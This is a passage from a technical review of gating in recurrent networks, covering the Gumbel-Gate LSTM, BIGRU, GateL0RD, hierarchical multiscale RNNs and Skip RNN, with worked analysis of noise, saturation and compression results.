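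This use avoids two of the difficulties with speech. The gate's role is clear because the network has no other way to take in the catchment's properties, and nobody has to decide whether one value counts as open or closed. But the distances between catchments still depend partly on arbitrary scales. Suppose two units have input gates of (0.8, 0.2) in catchment A, (0.4, 0.2) in B and (0.8, 0.4) in C, so that A is closer to C than to B. If the first unit's candidates were small, a network with input gates a quarter as large in that unit and candidates four times as large would predict almost the same river flow, but A would be closer to B. Comparing the logarithms of the gate values would solve this, because rescaling a gate shifts its logarithm by the same amount in every catchment.

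Other hydrological work takes its descriptions from other parts of the network or from separate models. In *NeuralHydrology*, Kratzert, Herrnegger and colleagues (2019) interpret an LSTM's memory cells, not its gates, as stores of water such as snow. *Basin2Vec* (2026) trains a network specifically to place related river basins close together, so similarity is part of the training objective rather than inferred from a gate afterwards.

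## Training with random noise to push gates towards 0 or 1

Ordinary training moves gates towards 0 or 1 only where this improves the predictions. To push them harder in that direction, Li and colleagues add random noise to the pre-activations of the input and forget gates during training. They call the resulting network the Gumbel-Gate LSTM, or G2-LSTM.

### Why a steeper sigmoid isn't enough

A simpler way to sharpen gates is to divide each pre-activation by a temperature $\tau$ below 1, which makes the sigmoid steeper. With $\tau = 0.2$, a pre-activation of 1 gives a gate value of 0.99 instead of 0.73. But dividing by a temperature is the same as rescaling the weights:

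$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{Wx+b}{\tau}\right) = \sigma(W'x+b'), \qquad W' = \frac{W}{\tau}, \quad b' = \frac{b}{\tau}$$

The steeper gate can therefore compute the same functions as the ordinary one. If a gate value of 0.7 works best for the task, training can shrink $W$ and $b$ to a fifth of their size and still produce 0.7.

The temperature does change training. With $\tau = 0.2$, the network starts as if its gate weights were five times as large. The gradient on $W$ is five times the gradient on $W'$, and each change in $W$ changes $W'$ by five times as much, so plain gradient descent moves the effective weights 25 times as fast. Li and colleagues expect the steeper sigmoid to harm training without guaranteeing gate values near 0 or 1. They used it with $\tau = 0.2$ as a second baseline, alongside the ordinary LSTM.

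### A coin flip with a usable gradient

The noisy gate with pre-activation $a$ is

$$G(a,\tau) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{a + \log U - \log(1-U)}{\tau}\right)$$

where $U$ is a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, separately for each gate and step.

The formula comes from a way of flipping a biased coin. Suppose a gate should be 1 with probability $\sigma(a)$ and 0 otherwise. One can draw $U$ and set the gate to 1 whenever $a + \log U - \log(1-U)$ is positive. This happens when $U$ is greater than $1-\sigma(a)$, so it has the right probability. The noise term $\log U - \log(1-U)$ follows the logistic distribution, as *The Concrete Distribution* (2016) notes in one of the two papers from which Li and colleagues took the method. (The name "Gumbel" refers to another distribution. The difference between two independent Gumbel variables is logistic.)

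Randomly setting a gate to exactly 0 or 1 provides no gradient for training, so the noisy gate replaces the jump from 0 to 1 with a sigmoid, which is steep when $\tau$ is small. The noise doesn't depend on the weights, so the gradient passes through $a$ as usual.

Li and colleagues prove how close the noisy gate is to a coin flip. For any $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 0.5,

$$\sigma(a) - \frac{\tau}{4}\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} \;\le\; P\bigl(G(a,\tau) \ge 1-\varepsilon\bigr) \;\le\; \sigma(a)$$

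The same bounds hold for values below $\varepsilon$, with $1-\sigma(a)$ in place of $\sigma(a)$. As the temperature approaches 0, the lower bound meets the upper one and the gate becomes a coin flip. The proof also gives the exact probability:

$$P\bigl(G(a,\tau) \ge 1-\varepsilon\bigr) = \sigma\!\left(a - \tau\log\left(\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}-1\right)\right)$$

However, Li and colleagues set the temperature to 0.9 in their experiments, where the proposition guarantees very little. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $a = 0$, the lower bound is 0.5 − 0.52, which is below zero. By the exact formula, about 12% of the samples are above 0.9 and 12% are below 0.1, so the other 76% are soft. At a temperature of 1, the noisy gate with $a = 0$ equals $U$, which is uniform between 0 and 1, and lowering the temperature to 0.9 changes this distribution only slightly. A temperature of 0.1 would put 89% of the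 samples in the saturated regions.

Li and colleagues report that the temperature had no significant effect on their results. That would be surprising if the method worked by making each sample nearly binary.

### How noise rewards large pre-activations

A better explanation is that noise makes small pre-activations unreliable. The noise has a standard deviation of about 1.8, so it can move a gate with $a = 0$ almost anywhere between 0 and 1, but it barely changes a gate with $a = 6$, which is far along the flat part of the sigmoid. The table gives exact values for a temperature of 0.9.

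| Pre-activation | Ordinary sigmoid | Range of the middle 80% of noisy values | Noisy values above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.08 to 0.92 | 12% |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.45 to 0.99 | 51% |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.88 to 0.999 | 88% |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.986 to 0.9999 | 98% |

Li and colleagues explain the method with an example in which gate values near 1 give a large loss and values near 0 give a small one. Repeated sampling then pushes the pre-activation down until the gate is almost always near 0. But an ordinary gate would also move towards 0 here. The noise matters more for a gate whose best value lies between 0 and 1.

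Suppose a gate multiplies a signal of size 1, and the result should equal $y$. With a squared-error loss, the expected loss under noise is

$$\bigl(\mathbb{E}[G]-y\bigr)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(G)$$

Without noise, training can set the gate to $y$. Noise adds the gate's variance to the loss, and moving the pre-activation away from 0 reduces that variance. Training therefore makes the gate vary less, even though this leaves some error in its average value.

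The strength of this effect depends on how often the noise occurs. According to *g2 lstm*, the notes that accompany Li and colleagues' code, each gate receives noise only with probability $p$, which was 0.2 in all the paper's experiments. The next table shows where the gate would settle in this one-step example, with the temperature set to 1 for simplicity. Each value is the ordinary sigmoid of the best pre-activation.

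| Best gate value without noise | With noise every time | With noise one time in five |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.96 |

So noise can saturate a gate even if the task itself favours a soft value. But a gate whose best value is 0.5 doesn't saturate, because neither direction is better than the other. When noise is applied one time in five, only the gate that was already near the end of the range saturates.

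Noise pushes a forget gate towards 0 or 1 more strongly than in this example because its effect accumulates over steps. With a pre-activation of 4, an ordinary forget gate keeps 83% of a stored value after ten steps. With noise at every step and a temperature of 1, it keeps 55% on average, and the amount varies from one run to the next. In a unit that has to store a value for many steps, raising the pre-activation further can prevent most of this loss.

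### After training

Li and colleagues define the noisy gates for training but don't specify which gates the network uses afterwards. The natural choice is to drop the noise, and keeping the temperature then makes little difference. At a pre-activation of 2, the gate is 0.88 without the temperature and 0.90 with it. Kunping Li, a different researcher, later tested the method in *Quantization Loss Re-Learning Method* (2019), whose diagrams show the noise only during training.

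*Gumbel-Gate LSTM の実装に関するメモ*, a programmer's notes on implementing the method, keeps the noise at test time and lowers the temperature from 1 to 0.01, so nearly every gate value is a random 0 or 1. A forget gate with a pre-activation of 2.2 would then keep the whole memory with probability 0.9 and erase it with probability 0.1. After ten steps, an average of 35% of the memory would be left, as with an ordinary gate of 0.9, but about two times in three nothing would be left. A gate value of 0 in such a network may therefore be due to chance rather than the input.

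### Accuracy in the original tests and later ones

Li and colleagues tested the method on a three-layer language model and two translation networks. Perplexity is better when lower and BLEU when higher.

| Training | Penn Treebank, perplexity | German to English, BLEU | English to German, BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LSTM | 57.3 | 31.00 | 21.89 |
| Steeper sigmoid | 57.5 | 29.73 | 21.64 |
| G2-LSTM | 56.1 | 31.95 | 22.43 |

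The noise improved all three scores, while the steeper sigmoid made all three worse. When Li and colleagues added a cache, which raises the probability of recently used words, the gap between the G2-LSTM and the ordinary language model narrowed from 1.2 to 0.7. They give one score per setting, with no measure of variation between training runs. They credit the ordinary language model's scores to the paper that introduced it. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of sharper gates from that of noise, which can improve a network by preventing overfitting. A control with equally strong noise but soft gates would help separate the two effects.

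Song, Jang and colleagues (2019) compared the G2-LSTM with an ordinary LSTM on many more tasks while testing their own gate in *Bivariate Beta-LSTM*. Some of their results follow, with the spread of the scores after each ± sign. In the digit tasks, the network reads an image one pixel at a time.

| Task | Measure | Ordinary LSTM | G2-LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer reviews | Accuracy (%) | 82.91 ± 2.40 | 83.31 ± 1.66 |
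| Movie reviews | Accuracy (%) | 80.37 ± 0.98 | 80.13 ± 1.10 |
| Types of question | Accuracy (%) | 94.42 ± 1.07 | 94.68 ± 0.37 |
| Nottingham music | Negative log-likelihood | 3.32 ± 0.11 | 3.23 ± 0.04 |
| Digits, normal order | Error (%) | 5.08 ± 0.01 | 3.53 ± 1.32 |
| Digits, scrambled order | Error (%) | 10.76 ± 1.34 | 9.47 ± 0.03 |

The two networks' accuracies differed by at most 0.4 percentage points on all six text-classification tasks, less than the spread. In image captioning, the G2-LSTM was slightly worse on seven of eight measures and equal on the other. It did better on the digits, where the network has to retain information for up to 784 steps. But an LSTM whose input gate was tied to $1-f_t$ did even better, with errors of 1.23% and 8.42%.

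Song and colleagues also use random gates, but they sample the gate values from a beta distribution, which can concentrate anywhere between 0 and 1. Their most elaborate version outperformed the G2-LSTM on all twelve text, music and digit tasks, although some of the differences were small. That version also links the input and forget gates and uses a learned prior, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of randomness. Still, the results show that random gates can perform well without being pushed towards 0 or 1.

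Kunping Li tested the noise in a network trained to recognise names in German text. F1 was 0.788 for the ordinary network and 0.791 with noise on the input and forget gates, which is practically no change. Together with Song and colleagues' results, this supports the claim that the noise rarely does much harm. The larger gains in translation have yet to be reproduced.

### Rounding the weights

If gates are saturated, small changes to their weights should have little effect, so Li and colleagues tested how well the networks worked after compression. In one test, they rounded the input and forget gates' weights to 0, ±0.2 or ±0.4 in the language model and to 0, ±0.5 or ±1 in the translation model. In another, they replaced each gate's weight matrices with lower-rank approximations, which take far fewer numbers to store. At rank 64, the language model's gate weights took up about a twelfth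 of their original space.

| Network | Compression | Ordinary LSTM | Steeper sigmoid | G2-LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank with cache, perplexity | None | 52.8 | 53.2 | 52.1 |
| | Rounded | 53.6 | 53.6 | 52.8 |
| | Rank 64 | 65.5 | 60.0 | 56.0 |
| German to English, BLEU | None | 31.00 | 29.73 | 31.95 |
| | Rounded | 21.97 | 25.14 | 31.44 |
| | Rank 16 | 29.56 | 28.82 | 31.28 |
| English to German, BLEU | None | 21.89 | 21.64 | 22.43 |
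| | Rounded | 16.03 | 16.72 | 20.29 |
| | Rank 16 | 19.99 | 19.87 | 21.84 |

These differences are much larger than the differences in accuracy, and they are the strongest evidence that the noise changed the gates. After German-to-English training, the compressed G2-LSTM did better than the uncompressed ordinary network in both tests.

Part of the ordinary network's drop in score came from limiting its largest weights. Rounding alone lowered its German-to-English score to 28.65, and also limiting the rounded weights to the range from −1 to 1 lowered it to 21.97. The same limit did not change the G2-LSTM's score, so the G2-LSTM either had no such large weights or did not need them. Its gates must therefore have reached extreme values in some other way, such as through many moderate weights acting together.

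Rounding weights is an indirect test of whether the gate values are binary. Kunping Li describes a more direct test, in which the input and forget gates were rounded to 0, 0.5 or 1 after training. The noise-trained network's F1 fell from 0.791 to 0.358, below the 0.494 that an ordinary network scored after the same rounding. F1 should have barely changed if the noise had made the gates nearly binary.

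That result would be strong evidence against the method if it were clear that Kunping Li had rounded gate values. Another version of the test limited the values to 0, 0.2 and 0.4, which would prevent any forget gate from keeping even half of its memory, yet F1 was much higher, at 0.688. Li and colleagues had rounded weights to these same values, so the test may have rounded something other than gate values. A network that Kunping Li trained from the start with rounding to 0, 0.5 and 1 reached 0.781, so three levels are evidently enough for this task if the weights can adapt to them.

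### Flat minima as an explanation

Li and colleagues suggest that the G2-LSTM performs better because it generalises better. They argue that noise moves gates onto the flat parts of the sigmoid, which makes the loss flat with respect to the gate weights, and that flat minima, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, tend to generalise better.

The evidence for the first step is good in the one layer whose gates were plotted. The second step holds for a gate that acts once, but a forget gate acts at every time step. In the earlier example of a 100-step memory, the gradient with respect to the pre-activation was far larger at a gate value of 0.99 than at 0.5, so saturating a forget gate near 1 can make the loss steeper. Also, the input and forget gates contain only half of an LSTM layer's weights, and the loss may be sharp with respect to the other half.

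The link between flatness and generalisation is disputed. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) shows that one can change the weights of certain networks to make the minimum arbitrarily sharp without changing the function the network computes, so the network generalises exactly as well as before.

The temperature is a simple example of this in an LSTM. A gate with weights $W'$ and no temperature computes the same values as one with weights $W = 0.2\,W'$ and a temperature of 0.2. The two networks make identical predictions on every input, but the curvature of the loss with respect to $W$ is 25 times its curvature with respect to $W'$. Flatness measured this way therefore depends partly on how the network is parameterized.

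Flatness may still matter. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) finds a strong empirical and theoretical basis for preferring flat minima, although both flat and sharp models can generalise perfectly in its synthetic tasks. A correlation between flatness and generalisation across similarly trained networks could also be useful. It is unclear whether flatness explains the improvement in this case.

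Two of Li and colleagues' findings suggest that saturation doesn't produce both better generalisation and resistance to compression. The steeper sigmoid lost less performance than the ordinary LSTM in ten of the twelve compression tests, which indicates a flatter loss around its gate weights, yet it predicted and translated worse. *g2 lstm* also reports that applying noise to fewer gates improved generalisation, while applying it to more gates increased resistance to compression. If saturation produced both benefits, we would expect them to increase together. A simpler explanation is that a little noise reduces overfitting, while more noise makes the gates robust but lowers accuracy somewhat.

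### What the sharper gates reveal

Li and colleagues also claim that their gates are easier to interpret. Their conference slides describe what gates should do in example sentences. In "I grew up in France … I speak fluent French", the input gate should open at "France", and the forget gate should then stay near 1 until the network uses the information to predict "French". In "I once left, but now I am back", the forget gates should close at "but" and "back", because "left" no longer applies. Testing these predictions would require finding the units that store the particular information involved.

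Li and colleagues plotted the G2-LSTM's gate values for the same decoder layer and sentences as in their histograms of the ordinary LSTM. The forget gates gathered near 0 and 1 and the input gates near 1, whereas the ordinary LSTM's values spread widely across the range. At a temperature of 0.9, noise alone can't produce such peaks, so many pre-activations must have been large in magnitude, whether or not the noise was on when they recorded the values.

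As a group, the forget gates had become more like switches, but a pooled histogram can't show whether this is true of individual gates. Li and colleagues also averaged the gate values over the whole layer at each word of some sampled sentences. Most of the words with low forget-gate averages were function words (such as conjunctions), punctuation, or words at clause boundaries. Li and colleagues conclude that the network discards old information and resets its state at boundaries.

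Sharper gates make an average gate value easier to interpret. If nearly every forget gate is close to 0 or 1, an average of 0.3 means about 30% of the units kept their memory and about 70% erased it. In an ordinary network, the same average could mean that every unit kept 30% of its memory.

But the average doesn't identify the units that erased their memory, and Li and colleagues didn't change any gates to see whether the translation got worse. Function words and punctuation are also common in any text, so we can't conclude much from their making up most of the low values unless we know how often they occur among all words. Counting the low values for each type of word over thousands of sentences, in both networks, would be a much stronger test.

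The input gates are sharp but almost uninformative, because a gate that is near 1 at every word could be replaced by the number 1. Li and colleagues take the high values to mean that the network keeps most of the information in each word. But the level of an input gate is partly arbitrary, so a low average doesn't show that a network couldn't encode a word effectively. Li and colleagues draw that conclusion about the ordinary network, whose input gates averaged less than 0.5 at meaningful words such as "wrong".

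This freedom may explain why the input gates moved to 1. In ordinary training, an input gate of 1 has little advantage over one of 0.5. Noise favors the gate near 1 because it is more reliable, and the unit can compensate by making its candidates smaller. The unit cannot compensate for a forget gate in this way, so the forget gate has to go to 0 to erase the unit's memory and to 1 to keep it.

Whether more gate values fall near 0 or near 1 depends on the task. When Song and colleagues plotted input gates for customer reviews, all the networks they compared, including the G2-LSTM, had more values near 0 than near 1. They suggest this is because only a few words in a review matter for judging whether it is positive.

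Li and colleagues left the output gates soft because performance dropped when they added noise to those too. They argue that output gates need fine-grained information. Kunping Li found the same pattern when adding noise to one gate at a time. F1 fell from 0.788 to 0.772 with noise on the output gate, but was 0.786 with noise on the input gate and 0.789 with noise on the forget gate. These results are consistent with output gates using intermediate values to carry information. But the noise itself could also have caused the drops, because an output gate passes it straight into the hidden state from which the network makes its predictions.

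### Using an exactly binary gate

Zhe Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Reading selectively via Binary Input Gated Recurrent Unit*, pointed out that the G2-LSTM's gates are still continuous. Their network, BIGRU, keeps the GRU's continuous update gate but replaces the reset gate with an input gate whose value is exactly 0 or 1. A sigmoid gives the probability of a 1, and the network draws the gate's value at random with that probability. To get a gradient through this draw, they use the straight-through estimator, which treats the draw as if it had passed the probability on unchanged.

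On four text-classification tasks, between 35% and 43% of the first layer's input gates were open, and accuracy was about two percentage points higher than with an ordinary GRU. For a large language model on the Penn Treebank, perplexity fell from 72.13 to 68.04. These improvements can't be attributed to binary values alone, because the new gate also serves a different function from the reset gate it replaces. A soft input gate in the same position would have been a useful control.

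The researchers counted a word as skipped if at least 90% of its input gates were 0. In two film reviews they examined, almost all the skipped words were conjunctions, adverbs and articles. Removing a fixed list of such words before training an ordinary GRU lowered its accuracy on all four tasks, which suggests that whether a word can be skipped depends on its context.

In BIGRU, a closed input gate means precisely that no new content enters the unit at that step. A skipped word can still affect the memory, because the update gate responds to every word and can make the unit forget some of what it holds.

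## Gates that can close completely

A unit leaves its memory unchanged at a step only if it loses none of the old contents and takes in nothing new. In an LSTM, this requires a forget gate of exactly 1 and an input gate of exactly 0, and the sigmoid produces neither. A GRU needs only one exact value, because its update gate controls both. In the convention where the gate multiplies the new content,

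$$h_t = h_{t-1} + z_t \odot (\tilde h_t - h_{t-1})$$

Even with $z_t$ at 0.001, the unit loses about a tenth of its old memory in 100 steps. At exactly 0, it loses none.

An exact 0 also makes updates countable. A unit with a sigmoid gate changes its memory at every step, so the number of steps that count as updates depends on the threshold a researcher picks. If a gate is exactly 0 for most steps, the updates are the steps where the gate is not 0, and counting them needs no threshold.

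### A gate function that reaches zero

Gumbsch, Butz and Martius (2021), in *Sparsely Changing Latent States for Prediction and Planning in Partially Observable Domains*, built a recurrent network, GateL0RD, around such a gate. The name stands for Gated $L_0$ Regularized Dynamics, where $L_0$ is the number of non-zero entries in a vector. They hypothesized that many hidden facts about the physical world stay constant for long periods and then change abruptly. A key's location, for example, changes only when someone moves the key.

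At each step, GateL0RD computes

$$
\begin{aligned}
s_t &= g(x_t, h_{t-1}) + \varepsilon_t && \text{pre-activation with noise}\\
\Lambda_t &= \max(0, \tanh s_t) && \text{update gate}\\
h_t &= h_{t-1} + \Lambda_t \odot \bigl(r(x_t, h_{t-1}) - h_{t-1}\bigr) && \text{memory}\\
y_t &= p(x_t, h_t) \odot o(x_t, h_t) && \text{output}
\end{aligned}
$$

where $g$, $r$, $p$ and $o$ are small feed-forward networks and $r$ proposes the new content. The gate is exactly 0 for every pre-activation of 0 or below. Above that it rises smoothly, to 0.46 at a pre-activation of 0.5, 0.76 at 1 and 0.96 at 2. GateL0RD can therefore keep a value exactly but can't replace one exactly, since an open gate still leaves a little of the old content.

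GateL0RD's output depends directly on the current input as well as on its memory, so the output can change while the memory stays constant. The memory only has to store information missing from the current input. In a GRU, the output is the memory, so a GRU that stopped updating would give the same output at every step.

### A price on every open gate

The gate function allows exact zeros, and a penalty encourages them. The training loss is

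$$\sum_t \Bigl[ L_{\text{task}}(t) + \lambda \sum_j \Theta(\Lambda_{j,t}) \Bigr]$$

The step function $\Theta$ is 1 if gate $j$ is open at all and 0 if it is closed, so the inner sum counts open gates. Each opening adds the penalty weight $\lambda$ to the loss. With $\lambda = 0.001$, opening a gate at one step lowers the loss only if it reduces the total prediction error over the rest of the sequence by more than 0.001. *A Review of Mechanistic Models of Event Comprehension* (2024) similarly describes the network as updating its memory only when the gain in prediction outweighs the penalty.

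The step function provides no gradient, so Gumbsch and colleagues use the straight-through estimator, as BIGRU does for its binary gates. Here, the backward calculation treats the step as a straight line with a slope of 1. The penalty's gradient on a gate's pre-activation is then

$$\lambda\,(1-\Lambda^2) \text{ if the gate is open}, \qquad 0 \text{ if it is closed}$$

Training therefore pushes hardest on gates that are barely open. The gradient is the same as for a penalty of $\lambda$ times the gate value, so the weights are updated as if the penalty depended on how far each gate is open, even though the loss counts the number of openings.

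A closed gate gets no gradient from the task either, because the gate function is flat below 0. The noise $\varepsilon_t$, with a standard deviation of about 0.32, can reopen it during training. A gate with a noise-free pre-activation of −0.3 opens about 17% of the time, and the task gradient can then adjust it according to whether opening helps. At −1, it opens less than once in a thousand steps. Gumbsch and colleagues switch the noise off for testing. When they varied its strength, more noise led to fewer openings with no noticeable change in accuracy.

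### The velocity of a billiard ball

In the Billiard Ball experiment, a simulated ball rolls across a pool table. The network receives the first two positions and predicts a path of 50 steps, using its own predictions as later inputs. A single position doesn't determine the ball's velocity, so the network has to store it. Because there is little friction, the velocity stays almost constant until the ball hits a cushion. GateL0RD had eight memory dimensions, each with its own gate. Gumbsch and colleagues trained 20 networks for each setting.

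| Penalty weight | Dimensions that changed during a sequence, on average | Prediction error | Memory in one example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Just under 6 | Close to the lowest | Five dimensions for velocity, several changing at each collision |
| 0.001 | Between 2 and 6 | Lowest | Three dimensions, a different one changing at each collision |
| 0.01 | About 2 | Close to the lowest | One dimension for each direction of motion |
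| 0.1 | Fewer than 2 | Higher | Not shown |

With a penalty of 0.01, the examples are easy to interpret. One dimension of the memory changes when the ball's horizontal velocity changes, another when its vertical velocity changes, and both stay constant in between. The memories of a GRU and an LSTM also change most around collisions, but many of their dimensions change throughout the ball's path.

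The most accurate setting, a penalty of 0.001, was harder to interpret. The example network still updated its memory at collisions, but two changes in vertical velocity could appear in different dimensions. Exact zeros make it certain when a dimension changed, but finding out what the dimension represents requires comparing many sequences.

GateL0RD with a penalty of 0.001 predicted the path better than the LSTM and GRU. The gap was largest when the networks had received the true position at every step of training, and only GateL0RD then made reasonable predictions. Gumbsch and colleagues suggest that the other networks had learned to keep re-estimating the velocity from true positions, which fails once the inputs are the network's own imperfect predictions. When training gradually replaced true positions with predicted ones, all the networks improved and GateL0RD still led, but by less.

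That smaller lead doesn't seem to come from exact zeros. In another test with the same training, a version of GateL0RD with an ordinary sigmoid gate and no penalty was just as accurate. A version whose gates could be only 0 or 1 was less accurate, which Gumbsch and colleagues attribute to its inability to mix old and new content. So even in a world with sharp events, the network benefited when open gates could take values between 0 and 1.

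### How many openings are events

In a second experiment, Robot Remote Control, an agent moves around a room, and once it reaches a terminal, its movements also steer a robot in another room. The network receives both positions as input, but not whether the agent controls the robot. At least one gate opened at 97.8% of the steps where the agent gained control, and at 8.9% of other steps.

The agent gains control in only half the sequences, and then at just one of the 50 steps. On average, a sequence therefore has about 0.5 steps where a gate opens as the agent gains control and about 4.4 where one opens at another time. So although a gate almost always opens when the agent gains control, only about one opening in ten happens at that moment.

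The same experiment gives better evidence that a sparsely changing memory is useful. In the training data, the agent's movements happened to grow larger over time. Gumbsch and colleagues then tested the networks on movements without this pattern. GateL0RD's error rose about sevenfold, from 0.00015 to 0.0011, while the GRU's rose about fortyfold and the LSTM's almost a hundredfold. They attribute the difference to GateL0RD mostly leaving the visible movements out of its memory, which gives it less opportunity to learn the misleading pattern.

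They also tried sigmoid gates with penalties on the size of the gate values instead of the number of open gates. These versions had even lower errors on familiar data but did badly on the new movements. The straight-through gradient is the same as that of a penalty on size, so GateL0RD's advantage more likely comes from a gate function that reaches 0 than from counting open gates.

The penalty can also make predictions worse. On varied recordings of a robot arm that lifted, pushed and flicked an object, GateL0RD predicted slightly worse than the GRU and LSTM with a penalty of 0.001, and slightly better than them without a penalty. The networks had to infer the arm's velocity, which changes continuously, so there was something to update at almost every step. Gumbsch and colleagues call the penalty counterproductive for systems like this.

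### Reaching, grasping, transporting and holding

Gumbsch, Adam and colleagues (2022) followed up with *Developing hierarchical anticipations via neural network-based event segmentation*, on how infants learn to anticipate the goal of an action. They trained GateL0RD on simulated hand movements, with a two-fingered robot gripper as the hand. In some sequences the gripper reached for an object, grasped it, carried it to a goal and held it there. In others it pointed at the goal or stretched the arm by repeating one random command. The network predicted both the next observation and the next action.

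With penalty weights up to 1, GateL0RD predicted as accurately as a version with a GRU in its place. At a weight of 1, its gates opened about four times per sequence, out of 400 possible openings across 16 dimensions and 25 steps. This weight can't be compared directly with the 0.001 in Billiard Ball, because the two experiments measure prediction error on different scales.

In the example of a full grasp, the memory changed when the hand reached the object, when the fingers had closed on it, and when hand and object arrived at the goal. These changes divided the sequence into four periods that correspond to reaching, grasping, transporting and holding. In the pointing example, the memory changed when the hand arrived at the goal, in the same dimension that had changed when the hand reached the object in the grasp example. There was no clear update during stretching, which is reasonable because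 the arm repeats the same command throughout and no new phase begins.

These are single examples, but results from a second network support them. Gumbsch and colleagues trained this network to predict the observation at the next gate opening. All ten trained versions predicted early in a reaching movement that the hand would be near the object, and early in a pointing movement that the hand would be near the goal. The timing of updates in these two movements was therefore consistent across training runs, whichever dimensions changed, but the predictions for stretching were scattered.

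The match was looser on the more varied recordings of lifting, pushing and flicking. GateL0RD predicted observations better than the GRU version but actions worse. In the example grasp from these recordings, with a penalty of 5, the memory changed strongly only when the hand grasped the object and when the object reached the goal.

### World models built on the updates

When updates are discrete, another network can use them as time steps. *Learning Hierarchical World Models with Adaptive Temporal Abstractions from Discrete Latent Dynamics* (Gumbsch, Sajid and colleagues, 2024) puts a GateL0RD cell inside a world model, a network that predicts how an environment will respond to an agent's actions. A higher-level network then learns to predict only the situations in which the GateL0RD memory would change. In one game, the memory changed when the agent found a key, picked it up, opened a door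 or left the room. In a simulation of a robot opening a door, it changed when the robot grasped the handle.

This world model also has a GRU that updates at every step, and its precise predictions use both memories. The gates that close thus handle slow, event-like information, while ordinary soft gates handle everything else. *Learning Robust Dynamics through Variational Sparse Gating* (2022) addresses the same problem with random gates that update only part of a GRU's state at each step.

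### One decision for a whole layer

Other networks make a single yes-or-no decision for an entire layer. *Hierarchical Multiscale Recurrent Neural Networks* (Chung, Ahn and Bengio, 2016) stacks LSTM layers and gives each one except the top a boundary detector that outputs exactly 0 or 1. The detectors determine whether each layer above the first copies its cell state unchanged, updates it as an ordinary LSTM would, or discards it and starts again from the new input. The first layer can only update or discard its cell state, because it receives new input at every step.

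| Operation | Condition | New cell state |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | No boundary in the layer below now, or in this layer one step earlier | $c_{t-1}$ |
| Update | A boundary in the layer below now, but none in this layer one step earlier | $f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t$ |
| Flush | A boundary in this layer one step earlier | $i_t \odot g_t$ |

When a layer copies its memory instead of updating it, nothing is lost. In a passage of 270 characters, the first layer updated at every character, the second 56 times and the third 9 times. That makes 335 updates in total, about 59% fewer than the 810 an ordinary three-layer network would make. When a layer does update, the ordinary soft gates still set how much old memory it keeps and how much new content it adds.

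Chung and colleagues describe a flush as completely erasing the layer's previous state. *Revisiting the Hierarchical Multiscale LSTM* (Kádár et al., 2018) points out that information from that state still gets through, because the input gate and the candidate content depend on the previous hidden state.

### One decision for a whole step

At each step, Skip RNN (Campos, Jou and colleagues, 2017) either updates its entire state or copies it. After each update, the network computes a number between 0 and 1 from its state. It adds this number to a running total at every step until the total reaches 0.5, which triggers the next update. If the number is 0.1, the network skips four inputs and reads the fifth.

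Skip RNN sets the number of inputs to skip before it reads them. This number depends only on the state at the last update, so a skipped step is not evidence that the skipped input was irrelevant to the network. In GateL0RD, by contrast, a closed gate means that the network processed the current input and left its memory unchanged.

Skipping updates worked well in several tests. With a small penalty for each update, a Skip LSTM learned to add two marked numbers in a sequence of 50 using 54% of the steps, while an LSTM that skipped 20% of the steps at random failed. On handwritten digits read pixel by pixel, a Skip LSTM reached 97.3% accuracy with about half the updates, compared with 91.0% for an ordinary LSTM. On labelling actions in video, GRUs that skipped a modest share of frames at random did as well as Skip GRUs. Neighbouring frames are so similar that it hardly matters which ones the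 network skips, unless it skips most of them.

### From simulated worlds to text

The simulated worlds suit a closing gate unusually well because their hidden facts are few and stay constant between events, and the input supplies everything else. Some facts about a sentence also stay constant for a while. For example, the grammatical number of a subject doesn't change before the verb, so a gate that reaches 0 could preserve it exactly, whereas the number units that Lakretz and colleagues found preserve it only approximately.

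In text, almost every word changes what is likely to follow, and the time scales measured in LSTM language models spread over a wide range instead of separating into constant and fast-changing parts. We therefore expect a penalty on updates to reduce accuracy somewhat on text, as it did on the varied arm movements, but Gumbsch and colleagues didn't test the penalty on text.

The boundary detectors provide the most direct evidence because Chung and colleagues trained them on text. The first layer's detector tended to switch on at or just after spaces, although nothing in training marked the words. It also switched on inside some words, such as between "tele" and "phone". The second layer's boundaries were harder to interpret but often fell between plausible phrases.

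Kádár and colleagues couldn't reproduce these boundaries, even though they started from Chung and colleagues' own code. Their networks predicted characters of the Penn Treebank almost as well as the original, at 1.27 bits per character instead of 1.25. When they halved the slope of the function that produces the boundaries, the score stayed at 1.27, but the second layer's detector marked 21% of characters instead of 9%. An ordinary three-layer LSTM with a simplified output layer reached 1.26. Good prediction evidently didn't depend on finding particular boundaries.

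Ten networks were consistent in where they placed the end of a reaching hand movement, whereas a small change in settings moved the boundaries in text. The architectures also differed, so text may not be the only cause of this instability. Training GateL0RD itself on text, with several random starts and penalty weights, would be a fairer test.

Later language models have used exact zeros in more limited ways. *Recurrent Neural Networks with Mixed Hierarchical Structures for Natural Language Processing* (2021) keeps one learned boundary detector but adds a second that simply switches on at punctuation marks. *Weight Sparsity Complements Activity Sparsity in Neuromorphic Language Models* (2024) uses a GRU whose units output exactly 0 unless their memory exceeds a learned threshold. This GRU is competitive with LSTMs on small language-modelling tasks, but the zeros are in the units' outputs,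 and soft gates still update the memory.

Skipping an input can still change the memory. *SparseGDN* (2026) saves computation in a linear recurrent model by skipping some chunks of the input. For a skipped chunk, the model writes nothing new to its memory but still applies the decay, so the old contents continue to fade.

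## Decay gates in linear recurrent language models

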